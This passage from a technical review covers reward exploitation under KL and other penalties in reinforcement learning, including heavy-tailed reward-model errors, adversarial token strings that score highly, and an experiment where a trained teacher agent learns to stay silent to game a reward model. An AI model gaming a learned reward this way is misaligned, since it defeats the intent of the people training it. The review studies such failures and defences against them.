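*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this to Rényi divergences, a family that includes $\log(1+\chi^2)$. It proves that a Rényi budget limits the gain in learned reward for tails that shrink like $\exp(-x^\theta)$, which are heavy when $\theta$ is below 1. The $1/x^3$ tail in the table is heavier than the theorem covers, but its variance is finite, so the Cauchy–Schwarz argument for chi-squared still limits the gain. Neither limit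 guarantees that the true reward rises.

### When KL is enough

But Kwa and colleagues also prove that loosening the KL penalty raises the expected true reward without limit if the error and the true reward are independent, both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit.

The tilting formula shows why, at least for tails thinner than exponential. With a true reward $R$ and an error $X$, each action's multiplier splits into two factors:

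$$e^{(R+X)/\beta}=e^{R/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}.$$

Because the true reward $R$ and the error $X$ are independent, the factor for $X$ cancels from the distribution of $R$, so the policy's true reward is the same as if the learned reward had no error. But if the error is heavy-tailed, the average of $e^{X/\beta}$ is infinite and no best policy exists.

Kwa and colleagues say that independence seems to fail in practice, and that the obvious ways of weakening the assumption make the theorem false. In their counterexample, the true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The learned reward is therefore right on average at every level of true reward. But if we keep only actions whose learned reward exceeds a very high threshold, nearly all of them are middling actions with lucky errors.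 Their average true reward stays finite however high the threshold. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the better actions in the middling range need less luck.)

Dependence could also explain the fall in gold score that Gao and colleagues measured, even if the proxy's errors had light tails.

### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two language reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and a larger one called Starling with 7 billion. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores for the chat model's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

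Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the chat model's log-probability of producing it was about −1,340. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL of about 13 and a gain of only about 0.02. They conclude that the rewards appear light-tailed, which suggests the errors are too. They could not search every sequence, so they may have missed extreme errors.

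Zhang and colleagues got a less reassuring result when they attacked a newer, 8-billion-parameter reward model. They trained a policy to find token patterns, many of which may be nonsense as text, that received abnormally high scores. Under a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. Ratings from a second reward model, used as a stand-in for the true reward, rose and then fell. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 and 4, those ratings leveled off instead of falling.

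The attack was unusual because the reward model saw only the response and not the prompt. All the penalties also had a weight of 1. A Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL, so it constrains the policy more at the same weight, which may explain part of its advantage. Still, the experiment shows that a reward can look light-tailed on ordinary text and behave differently when a policy is optimized against it.

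Someone monitoring training might notice such extreme scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online post about the theorem, originally said that it could be impossible to tell a policy of this kind from the reference by watching its actions. A reader objected that training has to sample the high-reward actions before the policy can learn them, and that their scores would stand out. The author accepted this and changed "impossible" to "difficult", but remained concerned about future training methods that people cannot inspect so easily.

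A simpler protection is to keep every reward within fixed limits. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a policy with KL divergence $D$ from the reference can raise its expected reward by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, which is about 0.04 at the KL of 0.003 in the table. The limits have to apply to each reward separately. If only the average reward is squashed into a fixed range, a policy can still raise the average through rare, enormous errors, and it then gains little from improving anything else.

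Limiting the reward can also make it less accurate. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to account for the size of huge gains and losses if its rewards were clipped. Limits also do not prevent ordinary exploitation, which occurs in the truck example even though the learned rewards all lie between 1 and 5.

These tests used rewards learned from comparisons. Heavy upper tails seem less likely when a reward exactly fits a noisily rational demonstrator, because higher-value actions are then more probable within any one state, so no rare action could have an enormous value. The danger would come from a reward network that generalizes badly from other states, as with overtaking on the blind bend (C).

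### Close to the clone, far from the demonstrator

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a policy can be close to the clone and still far from the demonstrator, even when rewards are bounded.

For example, suppose the demonstrator's coin always lands tails, while the clone's lands heads 1% of the time. The KL from demonstrator to clone is only 0.01, so the clone is excellent by the usual measure. A policy identical to the clone has a KL of 0 from the clone but an infinite KL from the demonstrator, because it sometimes produces heads and the demonstrator never does.

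Cloning can usually provide only a small KL from demonstrator to clone. Suppose the truck driver never took C, but the clone gives it a probability of 0.001. A KL penalty measured from the driver would forbid C no matter how weak it was, while a penalty measured from the clone still allows C half of the time at $\beta=0.5$.

### Why a careful imitator leaves room for exploitation

More data would make the clone more accurate but would not fully solve this problem. Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal imitator with any amount of data leaves room for exploitation. Their imitator considers every computer program that could predict the demonstrator's next action. It gives a program of $\ell$ bits an initial weight of $2^{-\ell}$, shifts weight toward the programs that predict the recordings well, and averages their predictions. This method, called Solomonoff induction, needs unlimited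 computing power, but it is a precise model of careful, open-minded prediction.

The argument has four premises:

1. The agent eventually meets a situation that has never occurred before and is simple to describe.
2. The recordings cannot rule out that the demonstrator would change behavior there. For every program that predicts the demonstrator, another makes the same predictions until the new situation and then predicts something different. The two fit the recordings equally well, so no recording lowers the weight of one relative to the other.
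3. The alternative program's relative weight depends only on its extra length. If describing the switch takes $\Delta$ more bits, the alternative has at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original.
4. Pursuing the reward is simple to describe. The alternative program needs a description of the reward, the new situation and a target score, plus instructions to search for a policy that reaches the target. It does not need a list of actions.

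Call the reward-seeking policy $\pi^*$ and the imitator $\xi$. Every original program has an alternative of this kind, so together the alternatives hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight. For any sequence of actions after the new situation, therefore,

$$\xi(\text{actions})\ \ge\ 2^{-\Delta}\,\pi^*(\text{actions}),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\xi)\ \le\ \Delta\ln 2.$$

If the switch took 100 bits to describe, the reward-seeking policy would have a total KL of at most 69 nats from the imitator, however long it went on operating. The bound doesn't depend on what the demonstrator would actually do in the new situation, so a demonstrator who would never seek reward in this way gives no extra protection.

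More recordings help only by making simple new situations scarcer, which happens extremely slowly. Even reaching time step $10^{12}$ is a new event, and it takes few bits to describe because the number is round. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest new event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The policy can also imitate the clone until such an event occurs, using none of its KL budget, and then use all of it.

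The theorem shows that the policy can reach almost the highest possible reward, but it doesn't show that this would do harm. For that claim, Cohen and colleagues rely on earlier work on imperfect objectives. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) supports the claim by giving conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent provably causes a catastrophe by pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes. Under the same conditions, simple or random behavior is safe, and limiting capability by the right amount gives valuable results. Marklund and colleagues also note that most examples of reward hacking in earlier literature are benign. The weakness of the constraint would matter much less in a task where even the highest-scoring behavior is acceptable.

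### A teacher that says nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Mixtral. They set up a conversation in which Mixtral played a student and a trained agent played the teacher. Another model rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward. The agent's reference policy was also Mixtral, which had been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

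A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. It was either too weak to matter once the agent found a high-reward strategy, or so strong that the agent never improved. The agent therefore had a strict KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation. A nat is the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural.

The agent with a budget of 20 nats learned to say nothing. The student usually answered silence with silence, and its empty replies counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Silence also used few tokens, so more replies fit into a conversation. The agent switched from double to single spacing to fit in still more. With 10 nats, the agent could not reliably keep the student silent, but it used most of its budget trying and partly succeeded.

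GPT-3.5-turbo then compared transcripts from the trained agents with transcripts from unmodified Mixtral:

| Teacher | Better than Mixtral | More complex or unpredictable than Mixtral |
|---|---|---|
| 10-nat budget | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat budget | 11.3% | 4.0% |

In a direct comparison, it preferred the 20-nat teacher to the 10-nat teacher only 17.7% of the time.

With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the reference does in only one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so they infer that the agent was further from the human data than from Mixtral. This inference rests on their judgment, not a measurement. Mixtral's large collection of training text may include broken transcripts with many empty turns. If so, Mixtral may have reproduced its data faithfully,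 and the data were a poor guide to how teachers behave.

The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can amplify simple behavior the clone has not ruled out while diverging little from the clone. It does not test the premise that reward-seeking is simple in general, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to reward and happened to score well. The evidence comes from one model and one task, and Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the four 10-nat runs because that agent had not learned to earn much reward.

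### Total KL and KL per step

The agent accumulated most of its KL divergence in the first few replies, because it had to take some unlikely actions to start sending empty turns. After several empty turns, Mixtral assigned high probability to another one, so continuing added almost no KL divergence.

The average KL per step can therefore make a policy look much safer than it is. A budget of 10 nats averages about 0.04 per token over 256 tokens, and half that over 512. Cohen and colleagues retrained the agents on 512-token conversations with the same total budgets. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20. More of the longer conversation took place after the switch, so halving the average KL per token did not bring the teacher closer to normal behavior.

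For this reason, they recommend that engineers think about the total KL of an episode. A fixed limit per step lets the total KL budget grow with the length of the task. If a policy can use KL later that it left unused in earlier steps, it will eventually have enough to switch to almost any simple behavior, which it can then continue with little additional KL.

Measuring occupancy, which helped in the insulin example, would not remove this problem, because long silences are plausible under the clone. A chi-squared penalty would be larger for the switch, but it would still measure distance from the clone.

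### Total variation is worse

Cohen and colleagues also show that some other distances give even less protection than KL. Moving a given amount of probability adds the same total variation whether it goes to a common action or to one the demonstrator never takes. The optimizer therefore moves as much probability as the limit allows to the actions with the highest learned reward. They prove that under a total variation limit, every action whose probability rises maximizes the expected reward, even if the reference is a perfect copy of the demonstrator.

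With a total variation limit of 0.05, the truck driver's policy moves 0.05 of probability from staying behind the truck (A) to C, which lowers its true reward from 1.288 to about 0.74. A KL limit at least restricts such a shift more tightly when the action is rare, as C is.

### From ideal imitators to trained networks

A cloned network can fail in the opposite direction from a Solomonoff inductor, by being too sure. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong et al., 2025) analyzes a clone that copies the recorded action frequencies in each state. If the recordings of a state happen not to include some action, this clone gives that action zero probability there. A KL constraint then forbids the action, even if it is good and the demonstrator takes it regularly. In states nobody recorded, the clone spreads its probability evenly over all actions. With ten actions available, a policy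 can then choose any one of them with a KL divergence of only 2.3 nats.

Neural networks fall somewhere between these cases because they apply patterns from one state to another. Cohen and colleagues' second premise therefore seems most relevant to situations unlike the recordings, where a network has learned little about what the demonstrator would avoid. The probability it gives a simple harmful behavior there depends on its architecture and training, and the theorem does not specify it.

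Wagenmaker and colleagues recommend training the clone to reflect uncertainty about the demonstrator, so that it tries a wider range of actions where data are scarce. They found that this makes later reinforcement learning more effective on robot tasks. But their reinforcement learning uses rewards observed from the environment. If the reward is learned and wrong, the wider range gives an optimizer more harmful actions to amplify.

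Cohen and colleagues' statement that all leading language models were KL-regularized to a predictive model is out of date. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes recent large-scale training that succeeds without an explicit KL penalty, and argues that correcting the reward is more direct than limiting how far the policy moves under a wrong one. The theorem shows that the penalty may be too weak, but it gives no reason to expect better protection from removing it.

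### An imitator that asks for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference, which they summarize as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it, instead of averaging over all of those models.

Suppose three models of the truck driver are plausible:

| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
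| First | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Second | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.683 | 0.293 | 0.023 |
| Lowest | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 |

The imitator could still choose C if it used the average, but not if it uses the lowest probabilities. The lowest probabilities add up to only 0.80, and with the remaining probability of 0.20 the imitator asks a person for help.

The imitator ranks models by weight and counts a model as plausible if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of all models ranked at or above it. If $\alpha$ is small enough, the true model of the demonstrator stays in the plausible set forever with high probability. While it does, every probability in the reference is at most the demonstrator's own, so the policy's KL from the reference is at least as large as its KL from the demonstrator. A KL budget measured from this reference therefore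 also limits the policy's KL from the real demonstrator, and the policy still can't do anything the demonstrator would never do.

The guarantee can require the imitator to ask for help often. To keep the true model in the set with probability $1-\delta$, $\alpha$ has to be below $\delta$ times that model's initial weight. If the true model took 1,000 bits to describe, a 99% guarantee would need an $\alpha$ of about $10^{-303}$. Such a small $\alpha$ keeps many models in the set, and the more they disagree, the more often the imitator asks for help.

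Requests for help become rarer, but possibly slowly. Cohen proved in earlier work that the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over unlimited time. A probability of $t^{-0.4}$ at step $t$ satisfies this condition, yet it produces about 6,600 requests on average in the first million steps. The result also assumes that the demonstrator is available to answer. A learner with only a fixed dataset may have to stop or hand over to someone else instead.

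Nobody can compute this imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues report no experiments with an approximation. They suggest an ensemble of models might be a step toward one, but are reluctant to rely on it where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers the relevant possibilities.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents a related method that does run on existing models. It draws an output from one of several models and is more likely to accept it if the models that assign it the lowest probabilities still assign it a fair one. If it accepts nothing after $R$ attempts, it gives no answer. The chance of a harmful output is at most $R$ times the average for the safest models, even though nobody knows which ones those are.

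In a small test, two ordinary image sources and one that hid secret messages generated pictures for 30 prompts. The method never returned a picture with a hidden message. It declined to answer 37% of the prompts when allowed one attempt, but answered all of them when allowed four. Long texts are harder because the overlap between the models' probability distributions can shrink exponentially with length, and the method would then almost always decline to answer.

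Kalai and colleagues designed the method for models that may be untrustworthy, and did not test it as a reference for reinforcement learning. With cloned policies, the method would help only if enough of the clones gave the harmful behavior a low probability. Clones trained on the same recordings have the same gaps in their data, so they may all assign too much probability to the same simple behavior.

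## When does the constrained policy merely reproduce the demonstrator?

A policy can avoid exploiting the learned reward simply because the reward has no effect on it. It then behaves like the cloned policy, which would have taken far fewer resources to train. This can happen for four reasons, each with its own test: the constraint is too strong, the recordings contain no alternatives, the reward and the policy train together, or the cloned policy is already optimal for the reward.

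### A constraint that overrides the reward

In the truck example, a policy with a KL penalty of $\beta=50$ overtakes (B or C) 30.4% of the time, compared with 30.0% for the driver. To check whether the reward has any influence, we can train a second policy with the sign of the learned reward reversed and everything else unchanged. At $\beta=50$, this second policy overtakes 29.6% of the time, so reversing the reward makes almost no difference. At $\beta=2$, the policy trained on the original reward overtakes 41.7% of the time and the one trained on the reversed reward 20.6%, so the reward clearly matters.

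This test does not require the true reward, because it compares only the actions the two policies choose in recorded states. Two networks trained on the same reward also differ somewhat, so the gap should be larger than the usual gap between random seeds.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) prove in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* that advantage-weighted regression (AWR) with a zero reward gives exactly the cloned policy. If all rewards are zero, all returns and advantages are zero, so every weight $\exp(A/\beta)$ is 1 and only the cloning loss remains.

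A constant reward can make the policy differ from the demonstrator if some recordings end early. With a reward of 1 per step, AWR gives more weight to actions followed by a long stretch of recording. With a reward of −1, it gives more weight to actions followed by a short stretch. If recordings of a walking robot stop when it falls, a reward of 1 per step trains the policy to stay upright.

### Recordings that contain no alternatives

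Suppose every recorded driver stays behind the truck. A support constraint then makes the policy stay behind too, however high the learned reward for overtaking. The constraint prevents overtaking both on a clear stretch, where a high reward is correct, and on a blind bend, where it is wrong.

Weakening the constraint shows whether the policy copies the demonstrator because the constraint is too strong or because the data are too narrow. If the constraint is too strong, the policy first shifts from some recorded actions to others. If the data are too narrow, the policy hardly changes until the constraint is weak enough to allow actions nobody recorded, where the learned reward is least reliable. In that case, collecting more varied recordings is a better fix than weakening the constraint.

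### Training the reward and the policy together

Many inverse reinforcement learning algorithms alternate between adjusting the reward and improving the policy. If this procedure works perfectly, it ends with a copy of the demonstrator. Write $\mu_E$ for the demonstrator's occupancy measure. Each reward update widens the gap between the demonstrator's learned return and the policy's, and each policy update narrows it:

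$$\min_\pi\max_{\hat R}\ \big[J(\pi_E,\hat R)-J(\pi,\hat R)\big]=\min_\pi\max_{\hat R}\sum_{s,a}\big(\mu_E(s,a)-\mu_\pi(s,a)\big)\hat R(s,a).$$

Suppose rewards must lie between −1 and 1. For a fixed policy, the gap is largest when the reward is 1 wherever the demonstrator goes more often than the policy and −1 wherever it goes less often. The gap then equals $\sum|\mu_E-\mu_\pi|$, which is twice the total variation distance. The policy updates therefore minimize a distance between occupancy measures, and the minimum is at $\mu_\pi=\mu_E$, where every reward function gives a gap of zero.

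The occupancy measure also determines the policy, because $\pi(a\mid s)=\mu_\pi(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\mu_\pi(s,a')$. A policy with the demonstrator's occupancy measure therefore chooses actions with the same probabilities as the demonstrator in every state it visits. In the truck example, this policy earns 1.288 and still overtakes on a blind bend once in 1,000 decisions.

This view is best known from Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon's 2016 work on GAIL. Different limits on the reward lead to different distances. CLARE's squared penalty, for example, gives a chi-squared distance from its blend of two datasets. If the reward can only be a weighted sum of a few features, such as speed and distance to the next car, the procedure matches only the averages of those features, so the policy may differ from the demonstrator in other ways.

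Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify a reward that solves the maximum-entropy version, which adds a bonus for random behavior. It is $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$, the log-probability of the demonstrator's action. At each step, the policy then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\log\pi_E(a\mid s)-\log\pi(a\mid s)\big]=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_E),$$

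which reaches its maximum of zero only when the policy equals the demonstrator's. Freezing this reward and training a new policy on it, with the same bonus, would therefore produce the demonstrator again.

We can test whether a policy has matched the demonstrator by training a new classifier to distinguish the policy's states and actions from demonstrations that the algorithm never used. With equal numbers of each, the best possible accuracy is $\tfrac12(1+D_{\mathrm{TV}})$. For the truck example, that is 56% for the KL-penalized policy at $\beta=2$ and 85% for a policy that always chooses B. If the accuracy is close to 50%, we can then freeze the reward and keep training the policy. If the policy moves away from the demonstrator, the reward updates were keeping it close. If it stays, the demonstrator's policy is probably optimal for the frozen reward.

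Without live runs or extra data, the procedure has even less information to learn from. Watson and colleagues note that imitation methods trained only on the demonstrations become a form of regularized cloning.

### A reward that makes the cloned policy optimal

Watson and colleagues deliberately construct a reward for which the cloned policy is already optimal. They start from the tilting formula for long tasks, where a policy $\pi$ maximizes return with a KL penalty of strength $\alpha$ for differing from a prior policy $p$. The prior usually gives every action equal probability. The best policy satisfies

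$$\pi(a\mid s)=p(a\mid s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\alpha},\qquad\text{so}\qquad Q(s,a)-V(s)=\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{p(a\mid s)}.$$

Since $Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]$, the reward must be

$$r(s,a)=\alpha\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{p(a\mid s)}+V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

The last two terms have the form $\Phi(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\Phi(s')]$, which never changes the best policy, so they can go. Using the cloned policy for $\pi$ gives the coherent reward:

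$$\tilde r(s,a)=\alpha\log\frac{\pi_{\text{clone}}(a\mid s)}{p(a\mid s)}.$$

For the truck driver, with $\alpha=1$ and a prior that makes the three actions equally likely, the coherent reward is 0.74 for A, −0.11 for B and −5.8 for C. Actions the driver takes more often have higher rewards.

Optimizing this reward is meant to improve behavior in unfamiliar states. In a recorded state, the reward is positive for the demonstrator's usual actions and negative for actions it avoids. In an unrecorded state, the clone should revert to the prior, which makes the reward zero for every action. A car that drifts onto the shoulder, where nobody has driven, therefore receives zero reward until it returns to the lane. If the usual actions in the lane earn 0.7 per step and $\gamma=0.99$, returning within five steps yields a discounted return of about 67, ignoring penalties. The clone could not infer this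 because it learned which actions the demonstrator took but not where they lead. Further training with live interaction or a dynamics model provides that information.

The penalty has to be weaker during this training than in the derivation. At the original strength $\alpha$, the penalty cancels the reward under the cloned policy, so every state is worth zero. At half that strength, the truck driver's state is worth about 0.28 per decision, while an unfamiliar state is still worth zero. Watson and colleagues found that a penalty for differing from the uniform prior made policies diverge, so they penalize the KL divergence from the cloned policy instead. Familiar states are worth more under that penalty too.

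In two small tasks with known dynamics, the coherent reward repaired many of the clone's errors without exceeding the expert. Watson and colleagues trained each policy in calm conditions and also tested it with random wind:

| Task | Expert | Cloned policy | Coherent reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many starting points, calm | 0.266 | 0.200 | 0.257 |
| Many starting points, wind | 0.123 | 0.086 | 0.107 |
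| One starting point, calm | 1.237 | 1.237 | 1.237 |
| One starting point, wind | 0.052 | 0.002 | 0.044 |

With one starting point and no wind, the clone never needed to recover, so there was nothing to repair. Wind pushed the clone into unfamiliar states, where it failed almost completely.

The coherent reward does not favor a better action if the demonstrator uses it less often. Halving the original penalty, measured from the uniform prior, makes the truck driver's policy stay behind the truck 85% of the time instead of 70%. The policy then almost never overtakes on a blind bend, but it also gives up good chances to overtake, so its true reward falls from 1.288 to about 1.15. This is technically reward exploitation, though far milder than always choosing C.

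Watson and colleagues found that ordinary networks typically output extreme actions in unfamiliar states rather than falling back on the prior, which creates false rewards that an optimizer can exploit. They used a wide final layer with a periodic activation function to bring the clone's predictions closer to the prior, and sometimes also adjusted the reward during training.

One can test whether a learned reward is of this kind by comparing it with the clone's log-probabilities in each recorded state. If both rank the actions the same way, the reward adds little in that state beyond what the clone contains. Starting the clone and the new policy from unfamiliar states then shows whether the extra training taught the new policy to recover.

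### Fine-tuning a large robot policy

Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, applied the method to π0.5, a large model that turns camera images and instructions into robot actions. They trained π0.5 on about 200 demonstrations of each of six simulated tasks, then froze it. A smaller policy, also cloned from the demonstrations, supplied the coherent reward and continued to learn through live interaction. The robot executed the average of the two policies' actions.

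The combined policy succeeded at least 90% of the time on five of the six tasks. On Threading, which requires a precise insertion, success rose from 14% to 92%. The original model had approached the hole inconsistently, and training made its alignment more reliable. The method made little progress on Nut Assembly, a longer task. It was the only method tested that did not perform worse than the original model on any task.

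On a real robot that had to push a cube along a track, the method reached near-perfect performance after 50,000 steps, or about 28 minutes of interaction. Cloning with 50,000 additional expert steps reached only about 50%. On Nut Assembly, however, more demonstrations worked better than live practice. With about 2,000 demonstrations, cloning improved from roughly 22% to 54% and beat every reinforcement learning method.

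These results are mainly evidence that training can repair a cloned policy. Scherer and colleagues warn that the method reinforces a demonstrator's bad habits, such as hesitation. The simulated experiments also used some information about the true reward, because each episode ended when the robot succeeded.

One baseline used the same smaller network, pretraining and recordings as the coherent method, but its reward was −1 per step until success, and it had no KL penalty toward the clone. Averaged over training, it succeeded in about 3% of Threading attempts, compared with about 79% for the coherent method. Signaling only when the task ended was therefore not enough, but because the baseline differed in both reward and penalty, the comparison cannot show how much each contributed.

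### Good policies from wrong rewards

The opposite mistake is to credit a learned reward with improvements that would have happened without it. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the true rewards in offline datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negated true rewards. They trained about 16,000 policies, using five algorithms on 15 datasets from D4RL and 15 from Meta-World, a collection of robot-arm tasks.

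Two of the algorithms, ATAC and PSPI, have theoretical guarantees of pessimism. The other three are conservative Q-learning; implicit Q-learning (IQL), which learns values only from recorded actions; and the decision transformer, which predicts actions from a desired return. The table gives ATAC's results on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

| Dataset | Cloning | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Reversed reward |
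|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Walker2d, medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

"Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, and "medium-replay" data from everything recorded while that policy trained. On the medium Hopper data, policies trained on any of the three wrong rewards did better than both the clone and the policy trained on the true reward. The policy trained with a zero reward kept the robot upright for essentially all 1,000 steps, compared with 541 for the clone and 808 for the policy trained on the true reward.

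The pattern also appeared in some Meta-World tasks. On a peg-insertion task, cloning succeeded 58% of the time, while ATAC succeeded 82% of the time with the true reward, 88% with zero reward and 92% with the reversed reward. On a bin-picking task, cloning beat ATAC whichever reward ATAC used.

Two details of the D4RL experiments make these scores hard to interpret. Li and colleagues used true scores to tune each algorithm's pessimism separately for every dataset and reward, which is impossible without the true reward. In the Hopper and Walker2d datasets with wrong rewards, they also removed the transitions in which the robot fell. Otherwise, an algorithm could have learned to fall as a way to stay within the data.

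Removing the falls affected the algorithms very differently. On medium Walker2d data, conservative Q-learning scored 81.4 with the true reward and 2.0 with zero reward. With the true reward but without the falls, it scored 2.1, so the zero reward does not explain the low score. ATAC scored about the same on these data with and without the falls. On medium Hopper data, removing the falls raised ATAC's true-reward score from 84.8 to 88.1, still below the 94.0 it reached with zero reward.

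### Why wrong rewards can work

Li and colleagues explain the results by showing that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem. Let $c(s,a)$ be 1 outside the dataset's support and 0 inside it, and let $\tilde r$ be the reward in the dataset, right or wrong. The problem is

$$\max_\pi\ J(\pi,\tilde r)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)=0.$$

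The policy must therefore stay within the data indefinitely. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct.

A pessimistic learner can outperform cloning. Suppose recordings of a walking robot stop just before it falls, so fallen states never appear in the data. The clone copies the recorded actions, including those that lead to falls, and falls with probability 1% at each step. The pessimistic learner assigns a reward of −1 to each step outside the data. If the reward inside the data is zero and $\gamma=0.99$, the clone's policy has a value of about −50 and a policy that never falls has a value of 0, so the learner can find the better policy without any reward for walking.

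This benefit comes from pessimism about where actions lead, not from a KL penalty measured from the clone. With zero reward, the clone itself maximizes the penalized objective, so the penalty alone would reproduce the clone's falls.

Whether staying within the data produces good behavior depends on the data. Li and colleagues define a dataset's positive bias by the worst result that a wrong reward can cause. They consider a set of possible rewards and every policy that solves the constrained problem for one of them. The dataset is $1/\epsilon$-positively biased for that set if each policy's true return is within $\epsilon$ of the best achievable. The full definition also includes a tolerance for approximate solutions.

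If $\epsilon$ is zero, the bias is infinite and it does not matter which reward is chosen from the set. This happens when the data come from an optimal policy and contain only its actions. But a dataset from an expert who occasionally makes serious mistakes may have little positive bias, because the dataset's support also includes those mistakes.

A dataset can also be positively biased if bad runs end early. Most of the Hopper and Walker2d datasets are biased this way, because recording stops when the robot falls. HalfCheetah runs always last 1,000 steps, so a run's length doesn't indicate its quality. On the medium HalfCheetah data, policies trained with wrong rewards did about as well as cloning. On the medium-expert data, which mix two levels of skill, these policies did much worse than cloning, because a policy can stay within the data by copying the less skilled half.

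Li and colleagues estimate the bias from the lowest of the three wrong-reward scores. If the best possible score is 100, the estimate for ATAC is $100/(100-91.5)\approx12$ on medium Hopper data and $100/(100-41.0)\approx1.7$ on medium-expert HalfCheetah data. The estimate requires the true scores, so it is more useful for checking benchmarks than for tasks whose true reward nobody can measure.

The bias is harmful when every recorded way of acting is bad, because staying within the data preserves the bad behavior even if the reward is correct. Li and colleagues warn that relabeling a dataset with a better reward may not remove social biases from the data.

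### Controls for an uninformative reward

Training with a learned reward should therefore have to beat both training with a zero reward and cloning. The comparison with zero reward shows what the reward contributes beyond the data and the algorithm, and the comparison with cloning shows whether the whole procedure improves on imitation. On medium Walker2d data, for example, ATAC with the true reward beat cloning by 18.7 points but zero reward by only 10.2, so nearly half of the apparent benefit did not depend on the reward.

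| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Learned reward, zero reward and cloning perform alike | The policy reproduces the demonstrator, or training failed in a similar way each time |
| Learned and zero reward perform alike, and both beat cloning | The data and the algorithm's pessimism caused the improvement |
| Learned reward beats zero reward | The reward contributed useful information |
| Learned reward does worse than zero reward | The reward did harm |

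Shin and colleagues ran such a comparison for rewards learned from preferences. They simulated a person who always prefers the behavior with the higher true return, fitted a reward to these preferences, and trained policies offline with AWR. In the results below, 0 is a random policy's score and 100 is the score of a policy trained with the true reward. The constant reward is the average true reward in the dataset.

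| Task | Learned reward | Constant reward | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 93.5 | 12.8 | 10.0 |
| Medium maze | 86.4 | −15.9 | −11.5 |
| Hopper, medium | 93.6 | 103.6 | 83.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 103.0 | 97.5 | 95.5 |

The last two columns show that only the mazes provide strong evidence that the learned reward was informative. Without those columns, it looks equally successful in all four tasks. The maze recordings show an agent traveling to many random places, so staying close to the data does not lead to any particular goal. The differences in the two robot tasks are too small to interpret with confidence, because each result averages only three random seeds.

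Similar scores can also mean that training failed. On expert HalfCheetah data, AWR scored 468 with the true reward and 511 with a constant one, though it scored about 4,100 with the true reward on medium-quality data. The comparison on expert data is therefore better evidence about the optimizer than about the reward.

A zero-reward control is the same as cloning in AWR but not in TD3+BC, which divides its value term by the average absolute value of $Q$. When all rewards are zero, this division magnifies any small errors left in the critic. A fairer control would keep the value weight from the run with the learned reward. If episodes can end early, engineers should also try a constant reward equal to the learned reward's average, since the sign of a constant reward can by itself encourage long or short episodes. Every control should get as much tuning as the learned reward does.

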